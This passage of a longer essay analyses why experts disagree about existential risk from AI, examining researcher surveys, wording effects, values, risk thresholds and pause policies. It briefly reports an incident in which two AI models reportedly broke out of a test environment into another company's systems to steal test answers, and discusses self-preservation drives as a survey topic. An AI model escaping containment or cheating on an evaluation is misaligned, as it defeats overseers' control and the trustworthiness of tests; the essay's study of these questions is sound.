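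I think a division into three is more useful, because differences in information, epistemic standards (including priors), and practical or moral values each call for a different response. People with different information can share it, and people who want different things can bargain or vote. People with different standards can agree in advance what would count as a warning, or test their methods on questions that will soon be answered. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule about the burden of proof belongs with practical and moral values, because it rests on a view about freedom and legitimate government.

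To test whether people are using a standard of evidence as an excuse, researchers could check whether they apply it evenly. A skeptic who distrusts long theoretical arguments for danger should also distrust long theoretical arguments that a pause in AI development would backfire. The concerned group said that a theoretical solution to alignment would make them far less worried, which suggests that they accept theory as evidence for safety as well as for danger. Nobody in the 2023 project gave both groups equally long and abstract arguments, one pointing towards danger and the other towards safety.

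## Surveys of AI researchers: what goes with a high or low risk estimate

The organisers of the 2023 debate chose its 22 participants because they disagreed. Surveys cover far more AI researchers, who weren't chosen for their views, and can show what the worried ones have in common. In three recent surveys, researchers gave probabilities, said how far they agreed with statements about AI, or named their greatest worry. Researchers who know more about AI safety tend to be more concerned, but the surveys can't show whether the knowledge or the concern came first.

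### Four ways of asking about disaster

The probabilities come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. From 5 to 24 October 2023, they surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered participants $50, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

Nearly everyone answered a question that assumed AI will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each person also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

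| Question | Respondents | Median | Share who answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

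Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the third question should get lower answers than the second, but its median was twice as high. The doubling overstates the inconsistency, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises from 47% to 51%, and a four-point difference between groups of this size could be due to chance.

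The first question got lower answers than the second from the same pool of people. If anything, its answers should have been higher, because it assumes very advanced AI and covers any extremely bad outcome. They may have been lower because giving a high figure to that outcome meant giving less to the other four.

Wording had a larger effect on dates. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is made up of tasks. The 50% date for every task was 17 years away when the organisers supplied probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when they supplied years and asked for probabilities. This effect of format matters because the skeptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 debate disagreed most clearly about timing.

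### What wording effects mean for a diagnosis

Groups that give different risk estimates may have answered different questions. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction alone by 2100. The researchers' 5% also covers permanent disempowerment and has no deadline. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show whether the groups have different values or different evidence.

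Wording effects also suggest that people partly improvise their answers, which makes it harder to detect what their estimates correlate with. If half the variation in people's estimates is noise, a true correlation of 0.4 between estimates and values will appear as about 0.28. A survey that finds no link with values is therefore weak evidence that none exists, unless it measured the estimates reliably, for example by asking about the risk in several ways.

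But wording can't explain most of the spread. Researchers' answers to the second question in the table ranged from 0% to 100%, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The information explanation predicts a narrow spread like this, since the models learned from overlapping text, but their developers may also have trained them to avoid extreme answers.

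Researchers could also interpret the same words differently. For example, they might disagree about whether a world in which AI runs everything and people live comfortably counts as severe disempowerment.

### Who gave higher estimates in 2023

In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents, which implies nearly 80% of the non-optimists. Optimists therefore tended to give lower risk estimates, but some link is unavoidable because both measures come from the same five probabilities. Simple wishful thinking should have led optimists to dismiss the worst outcomes, but almost half didn't.

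Grace and colleagues also compared the median answers of different groups:

| Group | Extinction or disempowerment | Extremely bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Studied in Asia | 10% | 5% |
| Studied in North America | 5% | 5% |
| Had thought a lot about the issue | 9% | 5% |
| Had thought little about it | 5% | 5% |
| Work in industry | 5% | 5% |
| Work in academia | 5% | 5% |

Industry researchers' median risk estimate was no lower than academics', even though they might have a financial reason to play down the danger. This is only weak evidence against such bias, because industry researchers were also less likely to respond. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected AI to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did, which may explain some of their greater concern. If so, that part of their concern comes from a belief about the technology.

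On the direct questions about extinction and disempowerment, people who had thought more gave higher estimates. The results from the question with five outcomes conflict. Grace and colleagues report that those who had thought more were much more likely to put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%, and less likely to put the chance of extremely good outcomes above 10%. But they also report that the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both groups, and that the median for extremely good outcomes was 15% among those who had thought more and 10% among those who had thought less. These results can't both be right for the same people, because the first has well over half of those who had thought more putting extremely bad outcomes above 10%, so their median would also be above 10%.

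Of the 671 respondents asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

### Familiarity with safety concepts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests that some experts doubt the danger from AI because they don't know the research on it. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a large machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. The paper doesn't say when the survey was done. Participants rated their familiarity with eight technical concepts and their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

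Most respondents knew little about AI safety. Only 21% knew *instrumental convergence* (the tendency of AIs with almost any aim to seek resources and survival) well or fairly well, and 23% knew *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) that well. Among those who knew scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew instrumental convergence were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23, and accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

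Field found two clusters of beliefs. In one, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off, and the catastrophic risks are overstated. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters come from correlations between answers, which would also appear if experts were spread evenly along a scale from one view to the other, so they don't prove that experts form two camps.

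Respondents also agreed or disagreed with statements rather than giving probabilities. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could consistently agree with both if they think 5% deserves attention and that people who say 20% are exaggerating. People who gave opposite answers may also differ in how high a risk must be to warrant concern, rather than in how likely they think a catastrophe is.

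Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most came from a fellowship that Field also took part in. Their average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them. Their average for the statement about turning AIs off was 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, too low for any of the seven to have agreed with it. If all seven knew the concept of scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%. They would then account for some of the difference between people who knew the concept and people who didn't, but not most of it.

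### Does knowledge explain concern?

Grace and colleagues warn that people may think a lot about AI's effects because they are already concerned. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation, from people who chose to attend a Harvard event more than two years after the 2023 survey. Before the event, their median estimate was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among researchers on the question theirs was adapted from. Self-selection may not explain the whole tenfold difference, because the wording differed slightly and AI had advanced between the two surveys.

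Social circles could produce the same link. People often learn terms such as "instrumental convergence" on fellowships or from friends who work on safety, and they may pick up an estimate of the risk there too. Some people also accept much of the idea without knowing the term well. In Field's sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, yet 51% agreed that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, so the two groups must overlap.

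A skeptic could use the same survey to argue that ignorance causes concern, because the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. The two kinds of knowledge are associated with opposite views, which is what we would expect if people simply studied what interests them.

Even if thinking about the issue makes people more concerned, the effect is too small to explain the largest disagreements. Going from 5% to 9% multiplies a person's odds by 1.9, while Nora's and Hugo's odds differ by a factor of 208. Eight weeks of argument in 2023 barely moved the skeptics' median. But the skeptics had already heard some of the case for AI risk, so new information might move a typical researcher further.

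Field used the right kind of test, randomly giving participants one of four short passages. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants became slightly more concerned, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Field takes this as a sign of robust worldviews, but the test could easily have missed a moderate effect because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 per passage.

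A better experiment would recruit several hundred researchers who know little about AI safety and record their estimates, values and social ties. It would then randomly assign them to one of three groups:

- The first would study the best arguments for and against AI risk alone for several weeks.
- The second would study the same material in discussion groups with safety researchers.
- The third would spend as long on an unrelated subject.

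Because people are assigned their topics at random, existing worries can't explain a difference between the groups. Comparing the first group with the third would show the effect of the arguments, and comparing the second with the first would show the effect of the company. The organisers should ask the same questions again a year later, in case people were only repeating what they had just read.

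A cheaper study could compare applicants who narrowly won one of the fellowships with those who narrowly missed out. The two groups should be similar, including in how worried they were when they applied. If their risk estimates differed a year later, the fellowship would be the likely cause, although the study couldn't separate the effect of what fellows learned from the effect of whom they met.

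### What worries researchers most

The largest of the three surveys did not ask for probabilities. From 20 June to 22 July 2024, researchers at University College London invited 99,516 people who had written AI-related preprints to take part. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 responses, from 4.3% of those invited. The paper reports a higher response rate, 7.6%, because it counts everyone who started the survey.

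O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the 3,718 written answers mentioned existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, and present the 3% as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative dangers.

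The 3% figure for existential risk depends partly on how the answers were sorted. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1%). Together the five categories add up to about 12%, but the true total may be lower because one answer could fall into several of them.

The result is also compatible with the 2023 survey, in which 38–51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A person's greatest worry depends on how likely something is, how bad it would be, how soon it could happen and whom they care about. Someone who ranked dangers only by expected deaths and gave extinction a 5% chance would put it near the top, since 5% of eight billion people is 400 million. Researchers who name misinformation either give extinction a much lower chance or don't rank their worries by expected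 deaths. The 2023 respondents also put misinformation first of 11 scenarios, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern.

In the UCL survey, researchers' worries varied with their beliefs about the technology. Among those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Disagreement about what AI will be able to do would produce this pattern even if everyone had the same values.

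O'Donovan and colleagues also compared researchers with the British public, using official survey data from 2023:

| View | Researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI can't have a positive effect on people's lives | Less than 1% | 36% |

Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differ far more about the benefits than about which harms to expect. Two people can therefore agree about AI's risks but disagree about whether they outweigh the benefits. That disagreement could be about facts, since researchers may know more about what AI can do, or it could depend on who expects to gain from AI.

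The two research teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the 2023 survey, and that asking for probabilities hides researchers' uncertainty. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, Grace replies that the UCL survey had a lower response rate and reported no check on whether non-respondents held different views. Grace adds that the 5% median in 2023 can't be explained by worried researchers being more likely to respond, because respondents who had barely thought about AI's effects gave the same figure. Skeptics who ignored the invitation could still have lowered the median if they had responded, since at least 85% of the people invited to each survey didn't respond.

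### Newer figures

The probabilities from the 2023 survey predate AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 and the rapid progress since. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 still described the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, Kauk still used the 2023 answers to represent researchers' views.

In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. But the examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, which would add up to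 about $100 billion over five years. An expert could expect several catastrophes of this kind and still think human extinction very unlikely.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. They could hold that view because they think the risk is high or because they would act even on a small risk.

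## Whether people with similar risk estimates want similar policies

Someone who wants to slow AI development may think catastrophe is likely, or may think it unlikely and want to act anyway. To tell which, we also need to know their risk estimate. If people disagree about AI policy because of evidence, those with the same risk estimate should want similar policies. If the cause is values, they may want different policies, and people with very different estimates may want the same one.

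### Four combinations of estimate and policy

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher complains that when colleagues dismiss AI risk, it's usually unclear whether they think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore a non-negligible risk. Both positions lead people to oppose restrictions on AI, even though they involve different estimates of the risk.

| | Wants a slowdown | Opposes a slowdown |
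|---|---|---|
| High risk estimate | Policy follows the estimate | Has a high threshold for acting, or doubts that a slowdown would help |
| Low risk estimate | Has a low threshold for acting, or expects a slowdown to cost little | Policy follows the estimate |

If evidence alone drove the dispute, nearly everyone would be in the top-left or bottom-right cell. Many people in the other two cells would suggest that values matter, although beliefs about the policy could also put them there. Even a perfect match between risk estimates and policy preferences wouldn't rule out values, because someone who dislikes regulation may convince themselves that the risk is low.

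Group averages can't show which cells people are in. Suppose 50 researchers put the risk at 20%, another 50 put it at 1%, and 55 of the 100 want a slowdown. Those 55 could be spread in very different ways:

| | Want a slowdown, case A | Want a slowdown, case B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 researchers who say 20% | 50 | 28 |
| 50 researchers who say 1% | 5 | 27 |
| Total | 55 | 55 |

A researcher's risk estimate almost determines their policy preference in case A but is almost no help in predicting it in case B. The average estimate is 10.5% and total support is 55% in both cases, so readers couldn't tell them apart from a survey that published only those two figures.

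The group averages in the University College London survey of AI researchers don't show whether those most worried about existential risk or alignment want fast development. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were five times as likely as those who didn't to name one of these as their greatest worry. According to Tech Brew (2025), they were also more likely to favour fast development. But only 5% of them named either worry, so the support for speed could have come entirely from the other 95%.

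### Skeptics who find a small risk too high

The 2023 debate between skeptics and concerned experts is some evidence that people can disagree about the risk and agree about what to do. One skeptic called both a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying "too damn high". The skeptics' median forecast for an outcome that bad was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%, so this skeptic was saying, in effect, that most of the disagreement shouldn't affect policy. Another skeptic told the concerned group that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Rosenberg and colleagues report that many skeptics found their own forecasts worryingly high.

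Whether a 1% risk and a 25% risk justify the same response depends on how much harm the response would do. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance that 60% of them die means 48 million deaths on average, and a 25% chance means 1.2 billion. Safety testing that removed the risk and did little harm would be worthwhile either way. But if a long halt to AI removed the risk and caused 200 million deaths by delaying medical research, it would be worthwhile at 25% and not at 1%. The skeptic's claim therefore holds only for policies that do little harm compared with 48 million deaths.

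These skeptics also might not support strong measures against existential catastrophe as the project defined it. Their median estimate of that risk was 0.12%, and someone who finds a 1% risk intolerable might tolerate one about an eighth as large. A few comments don't show what all 11 skeptics wanted, and the organisers' policy questions don't either, because they were about what governments would do rather than what they should do.

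Researchers with much higher estimates describe them in similar words. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gives at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and calls that "ridiculously high". Someone who heard only these descriptions would think Nanda and the skeptics agreed about the risk.

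### What researchers want

In the 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues, Grace and colleagues found broad agreement that society should give higher priority to research on minimising AI's risks. At most about half of respondents put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 10% or more, so the agreement probably extended well beyond the most worried researchers.

Support for safety research doesn't reveal much about people's values, because the research costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. People with very different risk estimates and thresholds can all support it. A policy with greater drawbacks should divide them more clearly. For example, when the University College London researchers asked whether companies should develop AI as fast as possible, about 40% of respondents were against and 29% were in favour.

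The survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 found a majority for slowing or stopping the most advanced AI, which is compatible with both case A and case B above. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two policies with very different downsides. To learn about values from the answers, we would have to compare people who gave the same risk estimate and see whether they chose the same option.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

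In July 2026, employees of competing AI companies signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI that automates AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

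The statement doesn't call for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" but that they wanted the option of one later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

People with very different estimates can want that option. Suppose one employee thinks there is a 5% chance that a slowdown will become necessary, and another thinks there is a 60% chance. Both should sign if developing the tools costs little and having them could prevent a disaster. An employee who would not slow down for a 10% risk could sign too, in case the risk turns out to be 50%. Signing therefore reveals little about a person's risk estimate or their threshold for slowing down.

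We can learn more from the signatories' personal comments. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, described a deadly race and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote only of a "possible need for coordination mechanisms", but wanted companies to start designing them before the government got involved. Gao may think the danger is greater or closer than Schulman does, or he may be less willing to accept it, but we can't tell from their comments because neither includes a probability.

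New evidence probably persuaded some people to sign. Nolan writes that the statement followed an incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. The incident seems to have alarmed many people inside and outside the companies, but we can't tell how much it changed the signatories' views without knowing what they thought before.

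### Do priorities change when estimates do?

Another way to test the link is to change people's risk estimates and see whether their priorities change too. The public event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes closest to this. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

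About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed a survey before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They also said how much they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
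| Median risk estimate | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean risk estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agreed that it should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The group's risk estimates and priorities both rose, and both changes were statistically significant. The jump in the median makes the change in estimates look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one.

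Kestin and Soares, who ran the event and wrote the paper, don't report whether the people who raised their estimates also came to see the issue as a higher priority. They did find a correlation of 0.29 between changes in estimates and changes in confidence. A similar figure for priorities would have been more useful here, but hard to interpret, because about 65 people already agreed strongly before the event and couldn't agree more strongly afterwards.

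The priority question is also a poor test of policy views because it is too easy to agree with. Before the event, 43% of participants put the risk below 40%, but only 7% didn't agree that it should be a global priority. So at least 36% gave an estimate below 40% and still agreed. A person who wants to ban advanced AI and one who wants a larger research budget could both strongly agree.

Participants who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more:

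| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before. The information explanation predicts this pattern, since newcomers heard more arguments that were new to them. The experts' decline is based on only two people. Before the event, familiarity did not correlate significantly with risk estimates, possibly because everyone had chosen to attend a talk about extinction.

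Newcomers may also have been more inclined to go along with the speaker. They answered the same questions twice, about an hour apart, and no comparison group heard a different talk. Kestin and Soares broke down the changes in risk estimates by familiarity, but not the changes in priorities, so we don't know whether newcomers' priorities also changed the most.

A stronger experiment would randomly assign people to hear arguments about how likely catastrophe is, with nothing about how bad it would be or what to do about it. Researchers would then ask whether they support specific policies, stating each policy's drawbacks. If the arguments changed people's estimates but not the policies they supported, differences in estimates would probably explain little of the policy dispute.

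### Factual reasons for a mismatch

Two people with the same estimate and the same values can still want different policies if they disagree about what the policies would do. One such disagreement is about whether a pause would work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race between a leading AI developer and a follower, with these chances of global catastrophe:

| | AI takes off in 18 months | AI takes off in 36 months |
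|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 87% |
| Both pause for 24 months and comply | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Only the leader pauses, at the best time | 29% | 49% |

In the faster case, a joint pause removes about 92% of the risk, and a pause by the leader alone removes about 64%. Someone who expects the leader to pause alone would therefore need a risk estimate about 1.4 times as high to justify a pause with the same downsides. That modest difference could still divide people whose estimates are near the threshold for supporting a pause.

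In this model, even a one-sided pause is much safer than racing. Someone who accepted its figures and still opposed such a pause would have to be weighing something besides catastrophe, most obviously the loss of the lead, since the follower overtakes after about 12 months. How much it matters who wins depends partly on facts, such as what the rival would do with powerful AI, and partly on loyalties.

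Beliefs about rivals can reverse a decision. Suppose two company heads both think self-improving AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it. One might build it because she expects a competitor to do so regardless, while the other might hold off because he expects the competitor to wait. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses this kind of decision with game theory, but argues that we don't yet have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of self-improvement.

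Many public arguments against slowing down depend on beliefs about whether a slowdown is feasible. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," a US Treasury official said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Someone could hold that view whether they put the risk at 0.1% or 50%. At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

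The same beliefs affect what very worried people do. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 but doesn't think people can prevent it altogether. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026 while sharing fears about rapid self-improvement. Someone equally worried might refuse to work with any AI company. The two would disagree about a fact if one thought insiders can make AI safer and the other thought they only make the company look respectable.

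People also disagree about how much harm a slowdown would do. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 59% of respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones still gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Someone who expects AI to cure common diseases within a few years will think a delay far more harmful than someone who expects modest gains will. This disagreement is partly about evidence, such as how many patients AI would save, and partly about values, such as how to weigh patients who would die during a delay against people not yet born.

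A survey could separate these possibilities by asking each person for two risk estimates, one assuming that AI companies proceed unimpeded, as in the Harvard survey, and one assuming that a particular slowdown is in force. The difference between the estimates would show how much they think the slowdown would change the risk. The survey would also ask them to estimate the chance that rival countries would comply, and the lives and income that would be lost because of the delay. If people gave the same answers to all these questions and still wanted different policies, values would be the most likely explanation.

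Their values might influence their factual answers, though. Someone who hates government control over research has a motive to conclude that China would cheat, and someone who already wants a pause has a motive to conclude that it wouldn't. To detect this, the survey could ask some people about rivals' compliance before mentioning AI policy and others afterwards. It could also ask whether the same countries would comply with agreements on subjects the respondents care less about.

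## Whether measured values predict beliefs about AI risk

If values bias people's estimates of AI risk, we should be able to predict someone's estimate from their values. To test this, researchers have to measure values with questions that don't mention AI. Surveys of the public have mostly found weak links between values and attitudes to AI, and few included a question about how likely a catastrophe is.

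### Measuring values apart from beliefs

Psychologists and political scientists have several ways of measuring values:

| Measure | What people do |
|---|---|
| Schwartz's value survey | Rate values such as security, power and helpfulness as guiding principles in their lives |
| Moral foundations | Judge how much care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty matter to right and wrong |
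| Cultural worldviews | Agree or disagree with statements about hierarchy against equality, and the individual against the community |
| Political identity | Place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative |
| Risk tolerance | Choose between gambles, or between a gamble and a sure payment |
| Concern for future generations | Say how much they agree that today's decisions should protect people in the distant future |

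The six moral foundations come from a theory by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. *Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025) uses factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of answers that vary together.

The worldview scales come from the cultural theory of risk, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed in 1982. According to *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), the theory predicts that people's views of different dangers will be correlated because each person's views reflect the same worldview. This could also explain why participants in the 2022 tournament who gave high estimates for one human-made danger tended to give high estimates for others.

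Political identity is a less direct measure of values. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* explains that people on the right tend to stress tradition, loyalty and authority, while people on the left stress inclusiveness, personal freedom and social justice. But people also pick up factual claims from their party, so a link between party and risk estimates may not come from values.

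Other scales can mix values with beliefs too. One scale of concern for future generations includes a question about whether people today can improve the distant future. Someone could care deeply about future people and still answer no, because they think nobody can predict what will help.

### How bad extinction would be, and how likely it is

Psychologists gave an early version of that scale to 402 Americans and also asked them about human extinction. These are the correlations, without controls for other traits:

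| Question | Correlation with concern for the long-term future |
|---|---|
| How bad would human extinction be? | 0.43 |
| How likely is extinction from any cause within 100 years? | −0.09 |
| If it happened, how likely is AI to be the cause? | −0.08 |
| What share of world income should go towards preventing it? | 0.09 |
| How high does AI rank among six extinction threats that concern you? | −0.20 |

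Only the first and last results are statistically significant. People who cared more about the future thought extinction would be worse, but not more likely. We would expect this if values set people's thresholds for acting without biasing their probability estimates. However, that explanation also predicts a clearer link with spending.

The negative result for worry about AI is partly due to the ranking, because people who cared about the future ranked climate change higher, which pushed other dangers down. When 397 people in another sample rated their concern about each danger separately, the correlation between caring about the future and concern about AI was 0.14. In a third sample of 903 people, there was no clear link.

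These results don't rule out bias among AI researchers. Most participants scored near the top of the scale, which makes correlations harder to detect, and the probability question covered extinction from any cause, not just AI. Most participants probably hadn't thought about AI risk long enough to form a well-considered estimate.

### Public attitudes to AI

The largest recent study, *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), used provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 country samples. It sorted people into 11 profiles by values and social position, without using their opinions about AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged from 49.1% to 62.2% across the profiles. If we treat this as a yes-or-no judgment, a range that narrow means the profiles can account for at most about 2% of the variation between people.

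The best single predictor was general optimism about science and technology. I hesitate to call that a value, since someone may be optimistic because they have seen vaccines and electricity improve people's lives.

A weak average link between a value and views of AI can also hide stronger links within groups. In one of the profiles, people who favoured secular reasoning had more positive views of AI, while in another they seemed to have more negative ones. Pooling the two groups would make secular reasoning look unrelated to views of AI.

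But "good for humanity" is an overall judgment, so someone who expects AI to cure many diseases could answer "good" and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%.

Cultural worldviews also predict attitudes to AI. *What Governs Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers about six uses of AI, and found that individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and skepticism about technology all influenced their attitudes. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises these results as showing that individualists were more positive about AI and egalitarians saw more benefits in it, whereas the two groups usually disagree about climate change. The 2022 study also found that the benefits people saw in AI influenced their attitudes to using it but not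 to governing it, so a value that predicts enthusiasm for AI may not predict opposition to regulation.

Political identity seems to matter less for AI than for some other subjects. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) controlled for demographics and found that people who were one standard deviation more conservative saw 0.22 standard deviations more risk in driverless cars and 0.14 more in medical diagnosis by AI. The figure for AI in general was 0.08, which was not statistically significant. More recently, *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans viewed AI science more negatively than climate science, but that their views of AI science were less politicised.

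Risk tolerance relates more clearly to the question of thresholds. In November 2023, researchers asked about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. According to NDTV's *Why women are more wary of artificial intelligence than men*, women averaged 4.87 on a ten-point scale and men 4.38. The researchers also used questions about lotteries to measure general attitudes to risk. Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk* reports that differences in risk attitudes and risk exposure help explain the gap.

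Deciding whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits requires a judgment, so a cautious person may rate the risks higher relative to the benefits than a bold person does, even if they agree on every probability. Exposure to AI could affect answers for factual reasons, because people whose jobs AI is more likely to disrupt have more to lose.

### What we know about AI researchers' values

In 2024, AE Studio, a company that works on alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 members of the effective altruism community, and reported the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The survey included standard scales for personality, moral foundations and risk-taking. AE Studio then trained a statistical model to predict the alignment researchers' opinions from their scores, and the model did better than chance. How much the researchers valued liberty was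 the best predictor of whether they supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI.

This is evidence that values are linked to policy preferences, but AE Studio doesn't report how strong the link was or whether people who valued liberty were for or against a pause. The analysis was also exploratory and compared many traits with many opinions, so some of the links could be due to chance. More than 60% of the alignment researchers supported a pause or dramatic slowdown. Many had probably joined the field because they were worried about AI risk, which leaves less variation in opinion for values to explain.

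Findings about the public may not apply to AI researchers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed both groups on policy for AI systems that might have subjective experiences. More religious members of the public were more likely to support regulating or banning such systems, while more religious researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage them.

None of these surveys compared the values of AI researchers or forecasters with their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether values biased the estimates in the 2022 tournament and the 2023 debate, but it would need many more participants than the debate's 22. A study of 22 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.57. For the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, a study needs about 125 people, and for 0.1 it needs about 780.

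### Lessons from research on other risks

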